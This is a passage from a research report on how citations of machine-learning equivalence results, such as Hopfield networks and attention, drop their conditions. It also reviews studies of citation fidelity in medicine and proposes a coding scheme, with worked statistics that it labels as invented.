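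Courtois and colleagues tested a related prediction, that a network trained by gradient descent can only interpolate between its training examples and will not find a general algorithm. They trained an image network to fill in shapes from their outlines. A simple general algorithm for this task is to move along each row of pixels, count the border pixels passed so far, and fill in the pixel if the count is odd. The network was almost perfect on shapes like its training shapes but failed on a very different one, so it had not learned the algorithm. Courtois and colleagues take this as support for Domingos.

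Their next experiment is harder to reconcile with his view. They designed a network that can carry out the rule exactly on single rows of 128 pixels. A width of 2 is enough in principle, but below a width of 8, training reached the solution only when it started very close to it. At widths of 8 and above, training reached it without that help. A network trained only on rows with 10 border pixels then handled rows with 20 almost without error. After a slight change to the architecture, such as a larger filter in one layer, training no longer reached the solution at any width.

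## Attention and Hopfield networks: an exact match for one operation

*Hopfield Networks Is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) proves the best-known result on attention and memory, an exact match between a memory model and only one operation inside a transformer. Domingos's formula, by comparison, covers a whole trained network but falls short of a true kernel machine. The Hopfield result holds for ordinary softmax attention, whereas the RNN result needs linear attention. The paper's memory model differs in important ways from the one John Hopfield published in 1982.

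### Three networks with one name

All three networks below store patterns $x_1,\dots,x_N$, each a list of $d$ numbers, and retrieve one by changing a state so that its energy falls. In the two older networks every number is 1 or −1. (Hopfield's first paper used 0 and 1, as the Nobel Prize website's *Popular information* page explains, but the difference is unimportant here.)

| Network | Energy | Update |
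|---|---|---|
| Hopfield, 1982 | $-\tfrac12\sum_i (x_i\cdot s)^2$ | Unit $j$ takes the sign of $\sum_i x_{ij}\,a_i$ |
| Krotov and Hopfield, 2016 | $-\sum_i (x_i\cdot s)^n$ | Unit $j$ takes whichever value gives the lower energy |
| Ramsauer and colleagues, 2020 | $-\tfrac1\beta\log\sum_i e^{\beta x_i\cdot\xi}+\tfrac12\,\xi\cdot\xi$ + constant | $\xi\leftarrow\sum_i p_i x_i$, where $p=\mathrm{softmax}(\beta x_1\cdot\xi,\dots,\beta x_N\cdot\xi)$ |

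The overlap $a_i$ is the dot product of the state with pattern $i$ over all units except $j$. The 1982 energy is the one given earlier in this report, with $W_{ij}$ written in terms of the patterns.

A small example shows what Krotov and Hopfield gained by raising the power $n$. Suppose a network of 21 units is updating one of them. Over the other 20, the state has an overlap of 8 with pattern A, which has a 1 in this position, and an overlap of 4 with each of patterns B, C and D, which have −1. A is the best match, so the unit should become 1. But the 1982 rule weights each pattern by its overlap, so the total weight is 8 for 1 and 12 for −1, and the unit becomes −1. With $n=4$, the totals are 520 for 1 and 204 for −1, so the unit becomes 1. In 2017 Demircigil and colleagues replaced the power with an exponential, which makes the totals 2,981 and 164.

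Steeper functions therefore keep more patterns apart. According to figures that Ramsauer and colleagues collected, the 1982 network stores about $0.138d$ random patterns if we tolerate small errors, or about 14 patterns with 100 units. The 2016 network's capacity grows in proportion to $d^{\,n-1}$, and the exponential version's reaches $2^{d/2}$, about $10^{15}$ for 100 units. At that limit, the network can hold a pattern steady but can no longer repair a damaged copy. For a network that can repair copies with 10% of their units wrong, the same theory gives a capacity of about $10^{8}$ patterns. Both exponential figures come from a limit as $d$ grows, so they are only rough guides at 100 units.

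### From the energy to attention

Ramsauer and colleagues wanted a memory that could serve as a layer in a deep network. Such layers need smooth functions, because training relies on gradients, so they let the state take any real values and chose a new energy. Its gradient is

$$\nabla E(\xi)=\xi-\sum_i p_i\,x_i .$$

One gradient step of size 1 therefore replaces $\xi$ with $\sum_i p_i x_i$, a weighted average of the stored patterns. This is softmax attention with $\xi$ as the query and the patterns as both keys and values. The inverse temperature $\beta$ corresponds to attention's scaling constant, which is $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ for keys of dimension $d_k$.

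A transformer's attention layer differs from this in several ways. It multiplies each token vector by learned matrices to get the query and the keys. The match still holds, because this step only determines where the state and the patterns come from, but the "stored" patterns change with every prompt and every layer. In the IBM Research interview *In search of AI algorithms that mimic the brain*, Dmitry Krotov lists this among the differences, since the memories in his own model stay constant while it runs.

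Matching transformer attention requires changing how the values are computed. Ramsauer and colleagues multiply the retrieved average by a matrix $W_V$, so each value is a function of its key. Because a transformer computes values directly from the tokens, they state in the main text that $W_KW_V$ is "replaced by just" $W_V$. This replacement lets the layer give different values to two tokens with the same key, which the Hopfield version cannot do.

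A Hopfield-style network also cannot be applied repeatedly if it stores values separate from its keys. Bhandarkar and McClelland (2025) describe such a network in *Neural Computation Without Slots*, and note that its computation coincides with self-attention but that it "cannot be run for multiple cycles". It takes in a query and returns a blend of values, which need not resemble any key and so may not work as the next query. A transformer's successive layers are not repeated updates of one memory either, because each layer has its own weights and patterns.

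The match does not cover the rest of the transformer. A layer has many attention heads, each with its own projections, and combines their outputs with another matrix. A skip connection adds the result to the token vector, whereas a Hopfield update replaces the state. Feedforward layers and layer normalisation have no counterpart in the 2020 energy. Krotov says that he and his colleagues brought these components into a single associative memory in their 2023 *Energy Transformer*, but that is a new architecture, not a theorem about existing transformers.

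The equivalence is thus exact only for an isolated part of the architecture. Ramsauer and colleagues claim more in one place, where they call a network built from their layers and skip connections "identical to the popular transformer and BERT models" (BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018). That is true only if the surrounding architecture includes the feedforward layers and normalisation.

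Researchers can also use the comparison to design new layers. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) starts from a more general Hopfield network, which reduces to self-attention in the limit where some of its variables adjust instantly. Dropping that limit gives a different layer, which the paper calls modern Hopfield attention.

### When one update is enough

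Suppose a network stores the patterns $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and starts from $(0.8,0.2)$, a damaged copy of the first. With $\beta=10$, the scores are 8 and 2, and softmax turns them into weights of 0.998 and 0.002. The new state is about $(0.998,0.002)$, so one update almost restores the pattern.

With $\beta=1$ the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, and the new state is about $(0.65,0.35)$, which is further from the pattern than the damaged copy was. The next three updates give $(0.57,0.43)$, $(0.54,0.46)$ and $(0.52,0.48)$. The state approaches $(0.5,0.5)$, the average of the stored patterns. For these two patterns, every starting point converges to that average unless $\beta$ is greater than 2.

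The theorem on one-step retrieval accounts for both outcomes. It defines the separation of a pattern as the gap between its dot product with itself and its largest dot product with any other pattern:

$$\Delta_i=x_i\cdot x_i-\max_{j\neq i}\,x_i\cdot x_j .$$

After one update, the distance from the state to the fixed point near $x_i$ is exponentially small in $\Delta_i$. For any chosen tolerance, one update is enough if $\Delta_i$ is large enough. A companion theorem bounds the distance to the pattern itself. If $f(\xi)$ is the updated state, then

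$$\lVert f(\xi)-x_i\rVert\le 2(N-1)\,M\,\exp\bigl(-\beta(\Delta_i-2rM)\bigr),$$

where $M$ is the length of the longest pattern, and $r$ is the distance from $x_i$ to the starting state or to the fixed point, whichever is larger.

In the example, $\Delta_i$ and $M$ are both 1. With $\beta=10$, $r$ is 0.28 and the bound is 0.026, while the actual error is 0.0035. With $\beta=1$, the only fixed point is the average, so $r$ is 0.71 and the bound is 3.0, which guarantees nothing because it is more than twice the distance between the two patterns.

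A high $\beta$ doesn't help much if the patterns are too similar. Suppose we replace $(0,1)$ with a vector of length 1 at an angle of 26 degrees to $(1,0)$, which reduces the separation to 0.1. Even if we start exactly at $(1,0)$ with $\beta=10$, one update moves the state to a blend containing 27% of the other pattern.

Ramsauer and colleagues state clearly in their main text that the update "retrieves patterns with one update for well separated patterns", but in their abstract they omit the separation condition and write that the network "retrieves the pattern with one update".

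### How later papers cite the theorem

Bal and Sengupta (2022), in *Sequence Learning Using Equilibrium Propagation*, build a Hopfield layer into a recurrent network that must settle into a steady state. They cite Ramsauer and colleagues for a "theoretical guarantee" that the layer converges after a single update "with exponentially small separation". This reverses the theorem's condition, since the error is small when the separation is large. They use the guarantee to justify applying the update only once at each time step. Their experiment on film reviews supports that choice better than the citation does, because the combined network did settle.

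*Modern Hopfield Networks Require Chain-of-Thought to Solve NC^1-Hard Problems* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2024) also mentions pattern retrieval "in a single update step" and guaranteed exponential capacity, without stating the conditions on either. Its theorems depend on neither property, so the omission doesn't affect them.

In *Attractor Memory for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) keep the condition, and it leads them to change their design. They adapt the error bound to a forecasting model and write that the separation between its stored structures must be "sufficiently large". The mathematical spaces in their first design overlap, which limits the separation, so they replace them with spaces at right angles to each other. An author who had read only the abstract of the 2020 paper would have had no reason to make this change. Hu, Hu and colleagues also keep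 the words "random patterns" when they repeat the capacity result, and describe the setting as "an ideal spherical retrieval paradigm".

Three papers from 2026 also differ in how they qualify the connection. *SuperLocalMemory V3* (2026), on a memory system for AI agents, credits Ramsauer and colleagues with a capacity of $O(e^{\alpha d})$. It omits the condition that the patterns are random, and the $O$ denotes an upper limit, whereas the theorem gives a lower one. The paper presents Hopfield networks as a theoretical foundation but says that the system it evaluates has no Hopfield component. *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (2026) says only that dense associative memory, another name for these models, is "closely related to transformer attention". *Predictive Associative Memory* (2026) calls the connection "a formal link" and adds its own caveat that the framework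 contains no associations between stored patterns.

### From "is" to the wrong network

"Hopfield Networks is All You Need", the original paper, has the strongest wording. Its abstract calls the new update rule "equivalent to the attention mechanism", but the main text and the appendix both say that it "is the attention mechanism used in transformer and BERT models". The main text then gives the note about replacing $W_KW_V$. The appendix repeats the derivation without the note, so a reader who turned there for the details would miss the one substitution that the match requires.

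Early press coverage kept the important qualifiers. The headline of Synced's *Sepp Hochreiter on Parallels Between Attention Mechanisms and Modern Hopfield Networks* (2020) refers only to parallels, and the summary beneath it specifies "a modern Hopfield network with continuous states". Hochreiter, the senior author, told Synced that he noticed the resemblance while looking for a way to explain attention in a lecture.

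Two years later, Quanta Magazine's *How Transformers Seem to Mimic Parts of the Brain* was more cautious than the paper. It reports that Hochreiter's team added a rule to Hopfield networks that "acts like the attention mechanism in transformers". The magazine corrected the article on 16 September 2022 to describe this connection more accurately. The article's boldest claim is that the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, "is basically" a transformer "in disguise". Brain Networks Laboratory's *How AI Transformers Mimic Parts of the Brain* (2022), which links to the article, has no "seem to" in its title. Quanta may have used that shorter title itself, since the article's web address contains the same words.

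InfoQ's *Transformers Can Mock Part of Human Brain* retells the Quanta article but omits the 2020 result and Hochreiter's group, which proved it. It credits two neuroscientists, James Whittington and Tim Behrens, with adapting the Hopfield approach, and says that Hopfield and Krotov had encoded memories as linear sequences. In the Quanta article, the transformer treats memories this way.

In the IBM interview, Krotov says that attention "could be derived from Dense Associative Memory by carefully picking the many-neuron interactions", and then gives the differences described above. Later he says that dense associative memory "can be reduced to a transformer mathematically". The second statement is easier to quote, but it refers to the whole transformer architecture instead of the attention operation alone.

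The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, which Hopfield shared with Geoffrey Hinton, brought Hopfield's 1982 network back into the news. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks' physics roots* (2024) carefully explains that network, contrasting its two-way connections with the one-way networks in use today, and makes no claim about attention. Real World Data Science's *The machine learning victories at the 2024 Nobel Prize Awards* (2024) says that the transformer "differs from Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines, or so it seemed initially". That wording suggests that the difference later disappeared, but the transformer still differs from the 1982 network.

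Some popular explanations avoid this mistake. DadOps' tutorial *Hopfield Networks from Scratch* says that attention is identical to "one step of a continuous Hopfield network", which names the right network and the single update, but not the separate values. By contrast, You On AI's *John Hopfield* describes the 1982 paper and says that "its mathematics was rediscovered inside the attention mechanism of every transformer". A post on a website for software developers goes further and says that Hopfield's 1982 equation and attention are the same operation. But the equation it matches with attention is from 2020, and a table later in the post lists how that equation differs from the 1982 rule.

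The example with patterns A, B, C and D shows that the claim about 1982 is false. Hopfield's original rule sets the unit to −1, while softmax with $\beta=1$ gives A about 95% of the weight, so the average at that unit is close to 1. Without its threshold, the 1982 rule is a sum of patterns weighted by plain dot products, which is linear attention with the keys as values. The original network is therefore closer to linear attention than to the softmax attention that most transformers use.

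### Whether the capacity theorem covers a transformer

"Exponential storage capacity" sounds like a promise about long documents, and the developers' post treats it as one, concluding that vectors of 768 numbers can store effectively unlimited context. The theorem behind the phrase is about random patterns of equal length. If that length is $K\sqrt{d-1}$, then with probability $1-p$ the network can store at least

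$$N=\sqrt p\;c^{(d-1)/4}$$

of them, where $c$ depends mainly on $\beta K^2$. Ramsauer and colleagues give two sets of values for which they have proved this, both with $p=0.001$. In 20 dimensions, with $\beta=1$ and $K=3$, $c$ is 3.15 and the formula guarantees 7 patterns. In 75 dimensions, with $K=1$, $c$ is 1.37 and it guarantees 10.

The growth is still exponential. With $\beta=1$ and $K=3$, moving to 64 dimensions, a common size for an attention head, raises the guarantee to about 1.7 million patterns. But attention with 64-dimensional keys uses $\beta=1/8$. If the coordinates of the keys are typically about 1 in size, $\beta K^2$ is only 0.125, so the theorem's conditions fail and it guarantees nothing. A guarantee of 1.7 million patterns would require coordinates of about 8.5. Training can lengthen keys and queries, so a given head might meet the conditions, but someone would have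 to measure that head to know. A head that fails them may still work well, because the theorem gives only a lower bound.

Other conditions are harder to meet. The keys in a real prompt aren't random, and related words may well have similar keys, which reduces the separation between them. Also, under the theorem, a pattern counts as stored if repeated updates converge to a point near it, but attention updates only once.

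In the theorem, a high capacity means that many patterns can be retrieved without interfering with each other, not that they are stored compactly. Hopfield's 1982 network holds all its memories in one set of connection strengths, which is 2,016 numbers for 64 units. The 2020 network keeps every pattern in full, as a transformer keeps every key, so 1.7 million patterns of 64 units each would take up more than 100 million numbers.

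Theorems that hold for every setting of the weights carry over to transformers more easily. Cao and colleagues prove that Hopfield networks with a fixed number of layers cannot solve certain problems, such as deciding whether two nodes in a graph are connected, assuming that two classes of problems differ, as most computer scientists believe. The proof does not depend on the memory retrieving anything correctly. Their networks are close to real transformers because they include feedforward layers and allow an independent value matrix "as in the original transformer setting". Other researchers had already proved similar limits for transformers directly.

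### Tests on trained models

For each attention head in pretrained BERT models, Ramsauer and colleagues found the smallest number of tokens whose softmax weights add up to 0.90. In the first layer of one standard model, most heads spread their attention over more than half of the tokens. Many heads in the middle layers concentrated on at most 1/32 of the tokens, and heads in the last layers mostly fell in between.

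"Hopfield Networks is All You Need" interprets these counts using its theory, in which a head that attends to a few similar tokens is in a metastable state, meaning a fixed point near the average of several patterns. The counts can't establish this, because each comes from a single update. In the two-pattern example with $\beta=3$, the first update gives weights of 0.86 and 0.14, so $k$ is 2. Repeated updates would settle at $(0.93,0.07)$, where $k$ is 1. Counting softmax weights also doesn't require any reference to Hopfield networks. The measurements are good evidence of how widely heads spread their attention, but weak evidence that the energy explains why.

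The heads that average over most of the tokens are the least like memory retrieval. Retrieval depends on a query, so if a head works as well when it ignores the query, it isn't retrieving anything. Ramsauer and colleagues suggest replacing these heads with fixed weights that depend only on a token's position, which would need 1,024 parameters per head instead of the 98,304 BERT uses to compute queries and keys.

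They also trained a small BERT model for 1.45 million steps and tracked the same count. Many heads in the middle layers switched to narrow attention after 9,000 to 10,000 steps, around when the loss fell sharply. They asked whether the switch was useful or a harmful side effect, which can't be determined from the timing alone.

More recent work uses "associative memory" in more than one sense. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI, applies the term to links between inputs and outputs that a transformer learns during training, and reports an analysis that locates them in the attention block's output weight matrix. Those links persist from one prompt to the next, whereas the patterns in the result by Ramsauer and colleagues are the tokens of the current prompt. Evidence for one kind of memory is therefore not evidence for the other.

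*Attention as Conditioning* (2025) argues that the idea of attention as associative memory "becomes useful when stated precisely enough to fail". It compares linear transformers with theories of how animals learn to associate a cue with an outcome. One of its predictions is that, under the paper's conditions, a weakened response will not recover after unrelated learning, because storing unrelated items can only leave the response to a cue unchanged or shrink it toward zero. Controlled tests on trained models found no recovery. This is a more demanding test than counting softmax weights, because a single clear case of recovery would have counted against the theory. But it applies to linear attention, not the softmax attention that Ramsauer and colleagues matched to Hopfield networks.

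## Measuring the loss of qualifiers in citations

Estimating how often citations drop qualifiers requires a sample of citing sentences chosen without regard to their wording, and a consistent way to compare each sentence with its source. In citation-context analysis, researchers collect citing sentences, pair each one with the claim it refers to, and record what happened to the qualifier. They then check that independent coders agree, and compare the results over time and by distance from the source.

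### A letter about opioids

In a well-known example from medicine, which Becker recounts in a *BMJ* editorial, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a five-sentence letter in 1980 about 39,946 hospital inpatients, roughly a third of whom had received narcotics. The letter reported that addiction was rare "in medical patients with no history of addiction". Its title, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", mentions neither the hospital nor the patients' histories.

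In 2017 Leung and colleagues published an analysis of the 608 citations the letter had received by that March. Pairing each citation with its source was easy because the letter has only one main conclusion. Two reviewers independently judged how each article portrayed that conclusion. Leung and colleagues also recorded whether the article mentioned that the patients were in hospital. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*, 72% of the citations used the letter as evidence that opioid treatment rarely leads to addiction, and 81% did not mention the hospital. The Washington Times (2017) gives the second figure as 491 of 608.

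Keeping these two codes separate is useful because an article that omits the hospital setting isn't necessarily misleading; it might cite the letter only to criticise it. But 72% and 81% add up to 153%, so at least 53% of the citations both used the letter as evidence and omitted the hospital setting.

*Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the letter had more than 1,700 citations on Google Scholar by September 2026. Fang and colleagues write that these citations "often" support the claim that opioids are not addictive, but the 2017 analysis covers only the first 608 of them. Many later papers may cite the letter as an example of bad citation, as Fang and colleagues do. Separating these uses requires reading the citing sentences, because the total counts both.

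### From hypothesis to fact

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced through the medical literature the claim that β amyloid, a protein known for injuring the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in muscle fibres and injures them in the disease inclusion body myositis. He searched 766 papers, found 242 that addressed the claim, and extracted their statements about it and the 675 citations supporting those statements. A second investigator checked the extraction for 17% of the papers.

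Ten of the papers had experimental data on whether the protein was abnormally present in the muscle. The four that supported the claim received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers. The six that weakened or contradicted it received the other 6%, although two of them came from the same laboratory as the four supportive papers.

Greenberg also found a hypothesis that came to be stated as fact through citation alone. Twenty-seven papers stated, with varying confidence, that the protein builds up before other abnormalities appear. One early paper said that certain deposits "may represent early changes". A later paper cited it to support the unqualified claim that the deposits come before other damage. Nine of the 37 citations supporting this idea were to papers that did not address the order of events.

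He measured how the main claim spread by counting citation paths, which are chains of citations linking one paper to another. Of the 220,553 supportive paths, 63% passed through one review paper. These totals are easy to misread because paths multiply quickly. If one review cites a source, three papers cite the review, and ten more cite each of those three, there are 34 paths back to the source. Three citations that misdescribed one study's results led to 7,848 paths, but that doesn't mean 7,848 authors made a mistake.

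*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports a similar pattern in research on surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. In a network of 72 studies, one that questioned the operation's effectiveness received only two citations. The researchers chose which claims to investigate in both networks, so neither gives a rate for medicine as a whole.

Other fields have broader samples. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) describes a study in which about 19% of 3,347 citing claims in leading psychology journals left out important nuances or misrepresented the source. In a sample of 306 ecology citations described in *MyCites*, 7.2% had no support in the cited article, and a further 11.1% relied on an article that could also support other readings, including the opposite one. The psychology category is closer to what we want to measure,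 but it doesn't separate missing conditions from outright misrepresentation.

### Hedging words over time

Reading every sentence limits the size of a study, so some researchers count words instead. In *Citations and certainty*, Small, Boyack and Klavans (2019) looked at more than a million biomedical papers, each with at least ten citing sentences, and counted how many of those sentences contained "may", "could" or "might".

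The share of citing sentences that contained one of the three hedging words fell by about two percentage points for each tenfold increase in a paper's citations. It also fell with the paper's age. For papers that were not mainly about methods, the share was 9.5% in the year of publication and 6.9% twenty years later. Sentences citing papers about methods contained fewer hedges throughout.

This could mean that authors forget the original hedges, but a biomedical hypothesis can also gain support over twenty years, which would justify dropping the "may". Small and colleagues favour the second explanation and treat hedging as a measure of how certain scientists are about a result. They did not compare the citing sentences with the wording of the cited papers, so their figures can't separate the two explanations. Papers still cited after twenty years may also have been better supported to begin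 with.

Theorems are different because their conditions remain necessary over time. "In the infinite-width limit" is as much a part of the result by Jacot and colleagues today as it was in 2018. A later theorem may remove a condition, but then an author should cite that theorem too. A fall in the use of qualifiers would therefore be better evidence of a problem in citations of equivalence results than in citations of medical findings.

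### Scoring 13 million sentence pairs

Chen and colleagues automated the comparison between source and citation. They started from about 42 million full-text papers and selected sentences with a single reference, in brackets at the end. They then used a language model trained for the task to pick out sentences that give background information, which are the most likely to report an earlier finding.

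Another model picked out the sentences in each cited paper that state results or conclusions. Authors rarely say which sentence they are citing, so the researchers paired each citing sentence with every selected sentence in the source. A third model gave each pair a fidelity score from 1 (completely different information) to 5 (identical information), and the researchers kept the highest score for each citing sentence. This produced about 13 million pairs, most of which scored around 3.5.

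Fidelity was slightly higher when authors cited recent papers, open-access papers, their own work or work in their own field. Citing within one's field, for example, raised the score by 0.03. All the factors in the analysis together explained only about 5% of the variation in scores.

The most relevant part of the study tests whether claims lose accuracy as they pass through intermediaries. Chen and colleagues found about 50,000 pairs of papers, published in the same field and year, that cited the same claim from the same source. In each pair, only one paper also cited an intermediary, a third paper that had itself cited the source.

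Papers that also cited an intermediary scored 0.06 lower on the five-point scale. The scores are tightly bunched, so this difference is not negligible. It is nearly a quarter of the typical distance between a score and its predicted value, which was about 0.26 in the main analysis.

The abstract's claim that this experiment "establishes" a telephone effect (named after the game of passing a whispered message along a line) is too strong, because matching on field and year leaves other differences between the papers. For example, an author who cites both a theorem and a survey may be summarising a whole area, and would probably paraphrase more loosely even without having read the survey. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that citing a paper is only a rough sign of having read it.

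They also found that when an intermediary had low fidelity to the source, so did the papers that cited both. We would expect this if authors copied errors from one paper to the next. But it could also happen if some claims are hard to paraphrase, because every author who tried would score badly.

### What these tools miss in theorems

The following invented sentences all restate the same existence result, that weights exist that make a linear attention layer perform a step of gradient descent on linear regression.

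| Invented citing sentence | Has "may", "could" or "might" | Conditions kept |
|---|---|---|
| For some weights, a linear attention layer takes a gradient step on linear regression. | No | All |
| Transformers can perform gradient descent on their prompts. | No | Only "can" |
| Language models may learn from their prompts by gradient descent. | Yes | None |

The third sentence claims the most, but a count of hedging words would rate it the most cautious because it contains "may". That word expresses doubt about whether a statement is true, whereas a theorem's conditions specify what the statement covers, usually in adjectives or phrases such as "linear" and "in the infinite-width limit".

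Adding "can" to the list would help with the second sentence, but it would also count sentences like "Transformers can process long documents", which isn't a hedge. The second sentence is also ambiguous, like the lecture slide discussed earlier. Its "can" may express either an ability of the architecture or a possibility about the transformers people use, and a word count can't distinguish the two.

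More sophisticated detectors look for patterns. *UnScientify* (Ningrum, Mayr and Atanassova, 2023) uses twelve groups of patterns, including conditional expressions and statements that a finding may not generalise. It also checks whether the uncertainty in a paper belongs to its authors or to the earlier work they describe, which would be useful for citing sentences. But it treats a condition as a sign of uncertainty, so it would probably flag "If the width goes to infinity, the kernel stays fixed" because of the "if", even though the sentence states a proven result. It might well not flag the same sentence if the condition were written as "in the infinite-width limit".

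A detector designed for theorems would need its own training data. *A Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words* (Chen, Song and Heo, 2017) cites an estimate that an accurate detector for a new field may need 3,000 to 5,000 sentences labelled by hand. A researcher who labelled that many could analyse the labels directly, without building a detector.

Fidelity scores at least use the source, but they measure overall similarity. If a citation drops "linear" from "linear transformers are RNNs", a reader could reasonably judge the information "mostly the same", a 4 on the scale. A careful paraphrase that keeps every condition but uses different vocabulary could easily score lower. Chen and colleagues caution that a low score does not correspond directly to a miscitation.

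Keeping the highest score also causes a problem when the source words its claim inconsistently. Domingos, for example, has "approximately" in his title but drops it when he restates the claim in the discussion. If a later paper repeats the looser wording, the method would probably match it to the sentence in the discussion and give the citation a high score, even though the qualifier is missing.

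### A codebook for equivalence theorems

It is unclear whether anyone has done a study of this kind in machine learning. Fang and colleagues studied a closely related subject, but they interviewed 12 reviewers and surveyed 203 researchers to learn how people check citations, and didn't code citing sentences. Chen and colleagues' data include computer science, where fidelity scores were about 0.2 lower than in biology. However, the model that identified results in the cited papers was trained on medical abstracts, which could explain part of this gap.

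A first study could cover eight source papers with 25 citing sentences each, for a total of 200 sentences, which is few enough to analyze by hand. The eight could include the papers on in-context learning by Akyürek et al., von Oswald et al. and Dai et al., the neural tangent kernel paper, Domingos's paper and "Hopfield Networks is All You Need".

The last two would be *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* and *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*. They concern nearly the same result and appeared within about a year of each other, but only the second has "Wide" in its title. If authors who cite the second paper mention width more often, that would be some evidence that titles affect whether citations keep the qualifier, though the papers differ in other ways.

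The sentences should be a random sample from all the papers that cite each source. Some papers may cite a source for something other than the equivalence, such as an experimental method, so the sample needs a filter. Bornmann, Wray and Haunschild (2019), in *Citation concept analysis (CCA)*, search citing sentences for terms that identify a particular idea. When they applied this to Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, "paradigm" accounted for more than 80% of the citations that mentioned one of his main concepts. Suitable terms here would include "gradient descent", "kernel" and "Hopfield", along with synonyms to catch citations that use other words.

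Before reading any citing sentences, the coders would write down each source's claim and its conditions as the theorem states them. They would then compare each sentence with that record on five points:

| Code | What the coder compares | Wording of the source | Example of an upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | Possible or actual, similar or equal, same outputs or same procedure | "can implement" | "implements" |
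| Limit | Width, step size or training time, and any scaling | "as the width goes to infinity" | "for neural networks" |
| Architecture | Standard or modified, the whole or a part | "linear attention" | "transformers" |
| Model | Constructed weights, weights trained on a constructed task, or a pretrained language model | "trained on regression problems" | "large language models" |
| Task | The data or problems that the result covers | "linear regression" | "in-context learning" |

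For each code, the coder would mark the sentence as weaker than the source, the same, stronger, unclear or not applicable. A sentence counts as an upgrade if it is marked stronger on at least one code. Separate codes are better than a single score because the grades have no single order from weakest to strongest. For example, "Language models may learn from their prompts by gradient descent" has a cautious verb, but its claims about architecture, model and task are stronger than those of the existence result.

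Coders should read the whole paragraph around each citation, because the qualifier may be in the sentence before or after. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which 83% of citations had their full context in one sentence. At that rate, one sentence would not be enough for about 34 citations in a sample of 200. It would also help to record whether the qualifier appears elsewhere in the paper, since several surveys discussed earlier include it in one place and omit it in another.

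Many citations assert so little that they need their own category. For example, the sentence "recent work has connected attention with gradient descent", followed by six references, contains no claim about weights, architectures or tasks. It would be unfair to count this as an upgrade, but counting it as accurate would make the literature look more careful than it is.

For inconsistent sources, the coders could record the wording of the title, abstract and theorem. A citing sentence that is stronger than the theorem but matches the abstract repeats a loss that happened in the source. If it is also stronger than the abstract, the citing author has strengthened the claim further. When a source has several versions, the coders should use the one available when the citing paper appeared. Otherwise they might blame an author for writing "secretly" when the title of the paper by Dai and colleagues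 still included that word.

### What 200 sentences could show

All the figures in this part are invented to show how the calculations work. Suppose the coders find 60 upgrades in 200 sentences, which is 30%. The 95% interval is

$$0.30\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.30\times0.70}{200}}=0.30\pm0.064,$$

or about 24% to 36%. This covers only the uncertainty from sampling. It assumes that the sentences are independent, so it would be best to take only one from each citing paper. Taking 25 sentences from each source also means that the 30% is an average over eight papers. A rate for all citations of these papers would have to give more weight to the ones with more citations.

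Now suppose two people code every sentence, each marks 60 as upgrades, and they agree on 85% of the sentences:

| | Coder B: upgrade | Coder B: no upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: upgrade | 45 | 15 |
| Coder A: no upgrade | 15 | 125 |

Some of this agreement would happen by chance. If each coder marked 30% of the sentences at random, both would mark the same sentence 9% of the time and both would leave it unmarked 49% of the time, for a total of 58%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the coders achieve:

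$$\kappa=\frac{0.85-0.58}{1-0.58}\approx0.64 .$$

This is usable, but it leaves much uncertainty. Counting only the sentences that both coders marked gives a rate of 22.5%, while counting those that at least one marked gives 37.5%. That range is slightly wider than the sampling interval, so collecting more sentences would not help much until the coders discussed their disagreements and tightened the rules.

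Each of the five codes also needs its own kappa, because coders can agree on most sentences by chance when a code is rare. If each coder marks the limit as stronger in 5% of sentences and they agree on 95% of sentences, kappa is only about 0.47.

The choice of denominator can change the result more than either of these. If 80 of the 200 sentences contain too little to code, the 60 upgrades are 30% of all the sentences but 50% of the 120 that state the result. Both figures are accurate, and a study should report both because people may cite a single figure without its denominator.

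Some upgrades may originate in the cited paper's own title or abstract. Suppose 35 of the 60 match that wording. Then citing authors introduced the upgrade in only 25 sentences, or 12.5% of the sample. They could have avoided the other 35 only by reading past the abstract.

Comparing groups takes a larger sample. To test for a telephone effect, we could compare 100 sentences from papers that cite only the theorem with 100 from papers that also cite a survey. If the upgrade rates were 25% and 35%, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −3 to 23 percentage points, so we couldn't rule out zero difference. If those were the true rates, we would need about 330 sentences in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

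## Why qualifiers get dropped

Dropped qualifiers have several plausible causes, and more than one may apply in a given case. Counting cases would show how often authors drop qualifiers, but not why. Most of the evidence about the causes consists of selected examples, or of patterns that more than one cause could explain.

### Citing a result as background

Authors often cite an equivalence result in an introduction to show that a subject is worth studying. If nothing later in the paper depends on the result's conditions, stating them takes up space for no apparent benefit. Two papers that cite the Hopfield theorem fit this explanation. Cao and colleagues left out a condition that their proofs didn't need, and Hu and colleagues kept one that their design relied on.

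Authors who need to justify a project may also benefit from a stronger claim. Spitale and Germani (2026) note in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that the distortions Greenberg traced in the β amyloid literature also appeared in eight of nine funded grant applications, often as part of the case for funding.

But an introduction can also give authors a reason to keep a condition. Dherin and colleagues pointed out that earlier results needed linear attention or a single head, because their own identity did not. If this explanation is right, authors should drop qualifiers mostly when they build on a result and keep them when they claim to improve on it. Coders could check this by recording the purpose of each citation. Even the cases here include exceptions, since Bal and Sengupta relied on one-step retrieval in their design and still reversed its condition.

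### Reading titles, abstracts and reference lists

Some authors may never have read the part of a paper that contains the condition. *Micropublications* (Clark, Ciccarese and Goble, 2013) cites Simkin and Roychowdhury's finding that authors had copied most of the citations in one sample from other papers' reference lists. Simkin and Roychowdhury inferred this from misprints. If dozens of papers give the same wrong page number for a source, their authors probably copied it from one another.

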